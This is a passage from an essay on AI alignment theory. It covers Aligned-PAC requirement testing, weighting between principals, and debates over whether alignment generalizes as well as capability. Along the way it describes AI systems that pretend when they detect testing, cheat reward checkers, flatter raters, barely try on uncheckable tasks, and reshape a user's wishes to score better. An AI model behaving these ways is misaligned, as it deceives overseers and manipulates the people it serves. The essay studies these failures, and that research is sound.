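A developer who wants only a certificate, not an estimate of the gap, needs far fewer cases. The tester draws 60 fresh requirements, tests each on 35 cases (2,100 in total), and accepts the system only if its average loss is within the threshold on all 60. A system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than a tenth of all requirements has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The test is strict, because a system that only just meets its requirements will probably fail by chance.

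All of these guarantees hold only if the system stays the same once testing begins. If the developers fix the failures and test again on the same requirements, those requirements have become part of the training.

### Training a system to meet them all

The tests apply to any finished system, however its developers made it. For training, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a procedure based on boosting, an established method for combining models. The developers train a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements, check it on fresh cases, raise the weight of the requirements it does badly on, and train another model on the new mixture. They repeat this many times, and the finished system picks one of the models at random each time someone uses it.

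They prove that this system will probably meet every training requirement with a little room to spare, under two assumptions. The first is that some single system could meet practically every requirement with a margin γ. The second is that, however the requirements are weighted, ordinary training finds a model whose weighted average loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is smaller than γ. The proof covers only the average loss over the random choice of model, so a few of the models could be dangerous if the rest were good enough.

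With 100 requirements, a difference of 0.1 between γ and ξ, and 95 percent confidence, the proof requires 24,355 rounds, each with a newly trained model. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice.

This result covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the question that matters most for alignment, which is when success on those requirements will carry over to unseen ones. Simple bounds exist if there are only finitely many candidate systems and the learner knows each one's exact loss, but a neural network doesn't meet these conditions. As they point out, learning theory often can't explain why modern networks generalize even to new examples of the same kind. So far, the theory shows how to test whether a system meets new requirements, but not how to train one that will.

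### Whose requirements?

The principal enters this theory through 𝒯. The distribution over requirements stands for somebody's intentions, and every guarantee holds for whoever that is. Suppose Ana and Ben give three requirements for a booking system these weights:

| Requirement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The fare is close to the lowest available | 50% | 10% |
| The journey time is close to the shortest available | 10% | 50% |
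| The trains exist | 40% | 40% |

The system that always picks the cheapest trip violates only the requirement about journey time. Its violation score is 0.1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben.

There is a limit to how far two such scores can differ. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. For a list like this one, it is half the sum of the differences between the weights, which is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. Now let *E* be the set of requirements that a system *h* violates. Then

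$$|V(h;\mathcal{T}_{\text{Ana}}) - V(h;\mathcal{T}_{\text{Ben}})| = |\mathcal{T}_{\text{Ana}}(E) - \mathcal{T}_{\text{Ben}}(E)|$$

$$\le \max_{S}\,|\mathcal{T}_{\text{Ana}}(S) - \mathcal{T}_{\text{Ben}}(S)| = d(\mathcal{T}_{\text{Ana}},\mathcal{T}_{\text{Ben}})$$

So a system's scores for two principals can differ by at most the distance between the principals' distributions. This is an elementary fact about probabilities and doesn't come from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's paper. The bound also holds for the smooth score if losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, because the score then does too.

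The fixed-goal booking system reaches the limit exactly. A system that met both people's wishes about fares and times but sometimes booked nonexistent trains would score 0.4 for each of them, so a system can serve two principals equally badly even when they want different things. If Ana has a certificate that her system violates at most 10 percent of her requirements, Ben can conclude only that it violates at most 50 percent of his. The same applies to Ana if she changes jobs and her weights come to match Ben's.

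The bound can be far too pessimistic. If Ana accepts fares up to 5 percent above the lowest and Ben accepts up to 6 percent, they count as having different requirements. Two people whose thresholds all differed slightly would be at the maximum distance of 1, even though almost any system that suited one would suit the other.

A model's accuracy on one group of people may be weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on census data from California to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One model used about 100 columns of data and another about 700. On new Californians, they were 87.5 and 87.6 percent accurate. On Texans, the first was 86.8 percent accurate and the second 77.3 percent. Testing on more Californians would not have revealed that difference.

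Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, assume a single true reward that marks each response to a prompt as good or bad. An existing model writes several candidate responses, and the learner has to pick a good one. If the model writes a good response at least 20 percent of the time, 15 candidates are enough to make the chance of having none less than 5 percent. They prove that the learner can learn to choose exactly when the set of possible rewards has a finite "alignment dimension", which is the largest number of choices between two responses for which every combination of answers fits some possible reward. If the learner knows only that the principal wants either the cheapest trip every time or the fastest every time, the dimension is 1, and one informative example is enough to tell which. If she might want anything in each case,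 the dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough. The theory assumes the true reward is fixed, so it doesn't cover a principal who changes her mind.

*Representative Social Choice* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, studies collective decisions based on a random sample of person-issue pairs from a whole population. Requirements could be sampled as such pairs too, but a system with a low average violation score could still fail a few people completely. If Ben's requirements made up 5 percent of the total, a system could violate all of them and no others, and its score would be only 0.05.

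### Where the requirements come from

We can't sample directly from Ana's intentions, so someone has to write the requirements down. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list this among the problems they haven't solved. A long list can still leave out important requirements if many of its entries are near-duplicates, and the weights determine how much each requirement matters.

The bound for two principals also applies to one principal and an imperfect list. Suppose 10 percent of what the car's developers care about concerns strange situations, and their list omits them all. The distance between the list and their intentions is then 0.1. A car that fails in every strange situation and does well everywhere else would get a perfect score on the list.

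Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest using an AI agent to write requirements, and warn that it may share blind spots with the system that learns from them. Software testing gives some reason to worry. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four language models wrote for computer programs. Almost a fifth of the tests failed to run. The rest covered the possible true-or-false inputs more than 93 percent of the time on average, but negative numbers only 23.8 percent and empty inputs 38.8 percent. Human testers also concentrate on normal inputs, so using people instead wouldn't necessarily fix this. For a car, the requirements most likely to be missing may be those about rare hazards, which separate requirements were meant to cover.

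The guarantees also assume that the tester draws each requirement independently. A program that picks at random from a fixed list does this, but real requirements tend to come in batches, for example from a meeting about stop signs or a review of one accident. Suppose a car violates a tenth of all requirements. The chance that 60 independent draws miss every violated requirement is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 percent. But if the 60 requirements are variations on three themes, and the car meets or violates each theme as a whole, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73 percent, even though the test still has 60 requirements.

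A generator that studied the system's failures and looked for more might find better requirements, but it wouldn't draw them from a fixed distribution, so the theorems wouldn't apply as they stand. Aligned-PAC therefore keeps the PAC assumption that Aaronson and colleagues criticize and applies it to requirements as well as cases. Ambulances can be new to the car, but they have to come from the same 𝒯 as the test requirements.

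### Behavior without motive

A car may violate its hazard requirement because its cameras are poor or because its training rewarded arriving early. The theory counts both as the same violation, but under Christiano's definition only the second could be a failure of alignment. A low violation score therefore measures competence and good aims together.

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and Shaked Shammah argued that a formal account of alignment is "not useful" unless it distinguishes "strategic" from "agnostic" misalignment, since otherwise it would count all technology as unsafe. The 2026 framework doesn't draw this distinction, but it avoids the objection because its thresholds allow a system to be imperfect and still acceptable.

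For many purposes, behavior is what matters. If the list included a requirement for cases where insurers pay for unnecessary operations, we could use the theory to distinguish the profit-seeking doctor from the devoted one without describing their motives. But someone would have to think of that requirement, and the profit-seeking doctor would have to behave the same way in the test as in practice.

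*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that this last condition matters. If a system can detect signs that it is being tested and act on them, no finite set of behavioral tests can identify its underlying aims, since a sincere system and a pretending one would get the same results. Such tests can still reveal failures and bound how a system behaves under test conditions. In Aligned-PAC, drawing fresh requirements stops a system from exploiting the ones it trained on, but doesn't stop it from recognizing that it is being tested.

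In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model motive as a bias, such as an agent's tendency to spend too much of its employer's money. The employer trains the agent to act in certain ways in some situations. The agent follows its training in those situations, but the training also shifts its bias, and the new bias guides it everywhere else. The employer therefore does best to overcorrect, training the agent to spend less than she would like in the practice cases so that it spends closer to the right amount in others. This works only if there are limits on the form the bias can take. If any pattern of bias is possible, training in some situations no longer helps in the rest.

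## Does the relational character of alignment explain why capability might generalize further?

Soares expected an AI system's capabilities to carry over to unfamiliar domains but its alignment not to. One tempting but hasty argument for this is that a system can take only its own properties into a new situation, and alignment is a relation to a principal, so alignment can't generalize.

The relational character of alignment doesn't by itself explain why capability might generalize further, because many relations extend to new cases. A street map is accurate only in relation to a city, but if a visitor checks 60 streets at random and finds no mistakes, she can be fairly confident that the map is right about at least 95 percent of the others. The truth of a belief also depends on how the world is, yet someone who learns the rule for leap years will have true beliefs about years nobody mentioned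 to her.

The relational character of alignment doesn't by itself prevent it from generalizing, because capabilities also depend on things outside the system. Whether a chess program wins depends partly on its opponent, yet it can beat a club player it has never faced.

A relation can also end without any change in the thing itself, as when Ana changed her mind, but this is a separate problem from handling new cases. A map can correctly show streets the mapmaker never visited, yet be wrong about a street she measured carefully if the city has since dug it up.

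If the relation does explain an asymmetry, it must be because of what the system is related to. The map is accurate if it matches the city, whereas a list of Ana's favorite restaurants in that city is accurate if it matches her tastes. Someone using a bad map will discover its faults whatever she went out for, because she will come to a wall where the map shows a street. But she could eat at every restaurant on the list for a year without learning that Ana dislikes half of them, because only Ana, or someone who knows her, can reveal that.

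### Training on the wrong data

Lucius Bushnaq makes this kind of argument in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (Goodfire AI, August 2026). By "being smart" Bushnaq means predicting things well and making plans that get you what you want. We can define this by reference to almost any part of reality, so almost any contact with reality gives a learner some feedback on it, but we can define being aligned with human values only by reference to those values.

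According to Bushnaq, this matters because developers never fully know what their training rewards. The data contain errors, the software has bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Training still improves general ability despite these mistakes. Suppose developers mean to train a model on weather records but accidentally use the Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be worse at reciting weather records than they hoped, but it may still know more and reason better than before. Even a model that earns its reward by cheating has to be fairly clever to get past a good checker.

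Mistakes in training a model's aims do more harm than mistakes in training its skills. Suppose developers want a model to have something like human empathy, but also train it on ten million calculus problems. An empathetic model might spend some of its effort wondering whether calculus is the best thing it could be doing. A model with a stranger aim that kept it focused on calculus would score slightly better, so the training would favor the stranger aim. Similarly, people who rate a model's answers may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, because a sincere model wouldn't always tell them what they wanted to hear.

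As Bushnaq recognizes, the model's aims in these examples don't match the developers' wishes from the start, on familiar cases as much as on new ones. The examples therefore support the first section's claim about what training produces, but not its claim about traits a system already has.

The comparison is also a little unfair. The model that read the Spanish Wikipedia acquired *some* capability, but not the one its developers wanted. Botched training in kindness will likewise give a model some aim, and that aim may suit somebody. When both targets are specific, training can fail to produce a particular capability as easily as it can fail to produce alignment with a particular person.

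The remaining difference is how useful the accidental result is. Better reasoning helps a model learn weather records later, because reasoning is useful for nearly everything, but an aim that happens to suit Ben does nothing for Ana unless she wants the same things. So the argument is strong for general abilities and weaker for capabilities whose success depends on a particular person, such as writing poems that Ana finds beautiful.

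Feedback seems to be poor for tasks of that kind as well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models that seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, which no program can check. This is one researcher's experience with models that have since been replaced, and the cause is unclear. But it suggests that the important distinction may be whether a task is easy to check, and that some capabilities are hard to check, as alignment is.

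### The right book in the library

Two of the usual arguments for Soares's prediction also rest on what the system is related to. One is that the world is simpler than the target. A few laws explain much of how things behave, while what people value is complicated, so a learner that prefers simple patterns will find the laws sooner. The other is that general ability does not determine the target. Many routes lead to roughly the same general ability, but what that ability serves depends on details of the training that nobody understands well.

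The best reply is that developers only have to make a model act on an idea of human wishes it already has, without describing those wishes themselves. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing, including novels, court judgments, philosophy and millions of complaints, has probably formed a detailed idea of what people want, because it needed one to predict the text. When this argument first circulated in 2022, its supporters noted that training GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had cost millions of dollars, while training it further to write summaries people liked had cost only thousands.

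Similarly, a reader who wants a 900-page book from a library needs only its shelf number. If the library holds a million books, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any one of them, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The complexity of human wishes therefore makes them hard to describe in full, but doesn't necessarily make it hard to pick out the right description from a set of existing ones.

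This answers the point about simplicity well but the point about the free parameter only partly. Twenty answers are enough if each one halves the number of goals that remain possible. In CoinRun, every ordinary training level fit both "reach the coin" and "go right", so adding more of those levels would not have distinguished the two goals. "Do what Ana wants" and "do what Ana will rate highly" are also similar goals, and most training data fit both.

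Evidence from larger models suggests that the pointer is easy to move. Jagadeesh and colleagues improved a model's results on most of their alignment tests by replacing only 5 percent of its reinforcement learning data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the extra training stage from section 5, in which a model reads about its intended values, improves how later alignment training generalizes. OpenAI found that a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the original bad examples, could reverse emergent misalignment.

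But if a little training can align a model's aims with its developers' wishes, a little more can misalign them, perhaps by accident. The same kind of model had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Capabilities seem less fragile, since that many bad examples would be unlikely to make a model forget how to read.

### What hits back?

Yudkowsky argues that capability has an advantage because reality "hits back". When a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. His critics answer that preference data also correct goals. Companies train models on human judgments of their answers, and AI systems can help produce more and better data of this kind, so training might correct goals about as strongly as it corrects beliefs.

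Others object that the loss function is what corrects a system in training, and that it may not match what people want. A reward based on people's ratings, for example, also rewards a system for fooling the raters. But a reward serves to change the system, not to describe anyone's wishes, and a crude signal can still produce a good change.

Suppose a developer asks a model whether it hates dogs and it says yes. She then asks whether it admitted to hating dogs, it says no, and she penalizes the lie. The model may have lied because it expected a person to lie there, and the penalty may teach it to be honest where a person would lie. That would be an excellent result, and it wouldn't have required a perfect measure of honesty. But the penalty may instead teach the model to avoid lying only when the evidence is still in the conversation, or it may teach something stranger. The developer can see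 that the model has stopped telling this lie, but she can't tell from that which lesson it learned.

Preference data carry information about the principal's wishes, but only for the cases she judges and only as accurately as she judges them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that a model has to behave well for the right reasons before anyone can be confident about its behavior in situations they can't check. For an ability like arithmetic, the same rules determine the right answers in situations people can check and in those they can't.

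### Judging and doing

One researcher argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capability, contrary to the usual claim, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Small children know what they want and can tell when things aren't going their way in unfamiliar situations, long before they can do much about it. Most adults oppose the creation of a super-plague, although they have no idea how to make one.

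The same researcher notes that in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part that predicts people's ratings (the "reward model") is often just a small addition to a large language model and seems to need much less training than the part that acts. A judge can also be cautious, because assuming that a doubtful outcome is bad usually does little harm. Someone who has to bring about a particular outcome in an uncertain world can't rely on such a simple rule.

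This is a good argument about judgment, but caution can harm some people. A system that withholds a medication dose whenever it is unsure will fail the nurse who needs it. A small reward model also works well partly because it is built on a large model that has already learned a great deal about people. Its size shows that judging takes little extra computation once that learning is done.

Relying on judgment is harder when good plans are rare. Suppose a system proposes plans at random until a judge approves one. The judge approves every good plan and one in 1,000 bad plans.

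| Share of proposed plans that are good | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, so its judgment generalizes perfectly. But as the task gets harder, nearly everything it approves is a mistake. A system that deliberately searched for the judge's blind spots would do even worse, and the researcher who made the argument agrees that reward models may have such blind spots. Proofs are a favorable example because a proof checker almost never approves a bad proof.

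Knowing what people want is also different from being motivated by it. Section 6 described models that could explain what was wrong with an action and then take it anyway in the simulation. Judging what Ana would want is a capability that a swindler can also use.

Another researcher, who reviewed both sides of the dispute in 2025, thought they were talking past each other on this point. The optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, that motive can guide it in a very wide range of situations. The pessimists ask whether the AI has such a motive, and whether the motive would survive everything the AI might later learn. Even if the optimists are right, the pessimists' questions remain open.

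### Which mistakes get corrected?

Bushnaq's other main argument concerns what happens after training. Suppose that, through some accident in the training data, a model has learned that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. Unprompted, the model looks for the error, finds the bad logarithm and recalculates it without relying on the habit.

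Suppose the training was meant to make the model value niceness, but the people rating it sometimes rewarded flattery. The model ends up wanting to do things that seem nice, and also wanting people to depend on it psychologically. If it notices this second desire, it may try to get rid of it, but it will decide whether to do so based on its other desires, which came from the same flawed training. It might give up flattery, give up niceness, or combine them into some new trait. An engineer's mistake can be revealed by a bridge collapsing, but no similar failure would show the model which choice its trainers would have preferred.

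Bushnaq finds the same pattern in human beings. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers but makes a student do worse on a mathematics test, so students learn to calm themselves. The desire for sex also led to children much more reliably before people used contraception, but few people see this change as a fault in their desires that they ought to correct.

Some people are more hopeful about reflection. One commenter on the dispute suspects that principles for weighing values against each other generalize very well, perhaps better than capabilities do. If thoughtful agents tended to reach the same principles, thinking about its values might bring an AI closer to ours. That agreement would require something like the objective morality discussed in section 2, and the AI would be aligned with those principles whether or not Ana shared them.

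In the bridge example, the model fixed its logarithm because the error kept it from reaching its goal. An error that doesn't get in the way may last for a long time. Claude Mythos 5's motivated reasoning may be an example, because its mistakes let it finish its task. So a system tends to correct the mistakes that interfere with its own goals, whether or not those are the ones that harm its principal most.

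A small calculation shows how much correction matters. Let *e* be the share of cases in which a system gets things wrong by some standard. Each month, use reveals and repairs a fraction *c* of the mismatches, and changes in the world or in people's wishes create new ones in a share *d* of cases. Then

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-c)\,e + d$$

and the share settles at *d*/*c*.

Suppose the model gets 10 percent of its logarithms wrong and repairs a fifth of the errors each month. The right answers never change, so *d* is zero, and after a year the error rate is about 0.7 percent. Suppose the fixed-goal booking system also starts with 10 percent of trips wrong for Ana. Her wishes shift enough to spoil another 1 percent each month, and she fixes a twentieth of the mismatches each month. The share of wrong trips will climb towards 20 percent. If she fixed a fifth of the mismatches each month instead,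 the share would fall towards 5 percent. If she stopped checking altogether, it would reach about 22 percent after a year.

The formula is crude, since mistakes don't appear and disappear at constant rates, but it applies to both capability and alignment. The chess program's *d* is also above zero when club players keep improving. Arithmetic does well because *d* is zero and almost any use of a number can expose a mistake. Alignment with Ana depends on how fast she changes and how often somebody asks her.

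### Who notices the problem?

If correction has to come from people, they need to be able to see what is wrong. One alignment researcher regards this as the main reason capabilities generalize further. Suppose developers train a system on human approval and expect to fix this signal whenever it fails. Whatever they use to notice the failure is then the real feedback signal, and it is also flawed, because people often can't tell where a problem occurred even afterwards. This matters less for capability, because nearly any signal on a reasonably difficult task will reward being more capable.

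Others think that AI systems could help people give better feedback, for example by criticizing each other's answers in front of a human judge. The researcher doubts this, since developers would need human feedback to find out which criticisms were helpful, and a hostile system would seek out the cases in which people are easy to fool. This seems right about hostile systems, but a system that only misunderstands its principal has no reason to seek out such cases.

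The same exchange raised the question of what the feedback is supposed to reveal, since what people ask for can differ from what they usually choose, as with Ana's flight to Lisbon. One participant replied that people's inconsistencies are mostly about borderline cases, and that people would reliably say they didn't want to be killed. That is a fair reply if the worry is catastrophe, but it helps much less when a system is choosing between a cheap train and a fast one, because most of its requests are borderline by that standard.

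People also have to keep up with what the system is learning. The 2025 review compares humans with animals that can't accumulate knowledge. Humans produce ideas, throw out the ones that don't work and build on the rest, which keeps putting them in situations their ancestors never met. An AI that could do this by itself would also keep creating new situations for itself.

The review illustrates this with a demigod called Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago to be good at passing on their genes. She made them enjoy wide views so that they would climb hills and look for food and danger. When she comes back today, some of them sit indoors exploring imaginary landscapes in a video game, and others take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. The abilities she gave them have carried over to spaceflight, but she could hardly have predicted what they now want.

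Whether human beings are still aligned with Ev, who designed them in the story, depends on what she wanted. If people one day replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that does the same job, she might be delighted or appalled. According to the story, either reaction would fit everything she did when she designed them. She would be surprised in either case, but we can't call her surprise a failure of alignment until somebody decides what she wanted. The story improves on the usual comparison with natural selection, which has no wishes, because it shows that this decision is missing.

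Ev also left for 100,000 years, whereas a sensible developer would stay and could watch the system, test it and look inside it. The review accepts that this difference is important, but doubts that people will stay involved in every step once AI systems can make discoveries on their own. In the formula, such a system would raise *d*, and its overseers would have to raise *c* at least as fast.

### Changing what counts as success

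As section 6 noted, the booking system could also raise its score by changing Ana's wishes. This doesn't work for arithmetic. A program that answers 58 to 23 + 34 might corrupt the software that marks its work, but any bridge it designs using that sum will still be wrong. If the booking system persuades Ana that slow trains are relaxing, it really does fit her wishes better, and no fact about the world will show that it is wrong.

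Suppose Ana wants the cheapest trip in 30 requests out of 100. The system persuades her to want it in 50 of the other 70, so it scores 80 against her current wishes. It still scores 30 against the wishes she would have had without its influence. Using her current wishes as the measure, the developers could truthfully report that the system's alignment had improved in conditions it never trained on.

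This works against Soares's prediction. Changing a person's mind may be easier for a system than improving a railway, so its alignment with people's current wishes could last longer than its capability to serve their original wishes. That isn't what anyone hopes for from aligned AI. The review raises a similar concern about companies that offer artificial friends, since people's strongest values come from their relationships with other people, and a product that competes with those relationships might change what people care about.

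It isn't always wrong to change a principal's wishes, though. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that, according to the review, carries a risk of disaster far greater than any benefit. Someone who agrees might want an AI to persuade officials to stop. But the AI would then need a standard other than the officials' present wishes to judge which wishes to change. Its ability to persuade wouldn't provide that standard, since it could also persuade people of false things.

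### What is left for each kind of system

The arguments about information, correction and influence affect fixed-goal and principal-following systems differently.

| Reason to expect alignment to lag behind | Fixed-goal system | Principal-following system |
|---|---|---|
| Most training carries little information about the principal's wishes | Applies to every wish the goal has to match | Applies mainly to the aim of following her, since it can learn her particular wishes later |
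| People's wishes are more complicated than the world | Applies, unless the model has already learned them | Makes her wishes harder to learn, which is a problem of capability |
| The target is a free parameter | Applies | Applies to the choice of aim and of principal |
| Nothing corrects a mismatch later | Applies unless people retrain it | Fails for mistakes about her wishes, but applies to a flaw in the aim itself |
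| The principal changes her mind | Applies | Fails, if it can find out |
| The system can change her wishes | Applies if it has some reason to want her approval | Applies, and following her wishes may give it a reason |

For a fixed-goal system, most of the case for an asymmetry still holds. Its developers have to get every important wish into the goal during training, using feedback that is often poor. If they leave something out, the system will keep pursuing the goal they gave it, and getting smarter will only make it better at that. Even if the goal matches everything Ana wants, it will stop matching when her wishes change. Good judgment doesn't solve this, because the system may understand that Ana now wants the fast train and still book the cheap one.

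For a principal-following system, most of these difficulties become ordinary questions of fact. What Ana wants today is a fact about the world, like the train timetable. If the system wrongly believes that she likes early trains, her complaint will count as evidence against that belief, just as the failed simulation counted against the bad logarithm. The system has a reason to correct the mistake, because it gets in the way of what the system is trying to do. The more capable the system becomes, the better it should get at serving her. The optimists' argument is strongest in this case, where alignment could reasonably be said to generalize along with capability.

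Bushnaq accepts that an AI might want to value what its trainers want it to value, but adds that someone first has to instill that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's other desires. This seems to be the central difficulty. If the system aims at Ana's approval when it should aim at her wishes, it will learn from her complaints how to avoid complaints, so it will correct its mistakes about her without correcting its aim. It also won't correct a mistake about who its principal is, as when it obeys a thief with Ana's password.

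The relation therefore gives capability an advantage where a system needs a particular person to correct it. A fixed-goal system needs correction on every wish its goal has to match, but it can't learn from the correction unless someone retrains it. A principal-following system can learn from Ana what she wants for particular trips as it works. It still depends on its developers having aimed it at her wishes, and any mistake they made there may not show until her wishes differ from what she approves.
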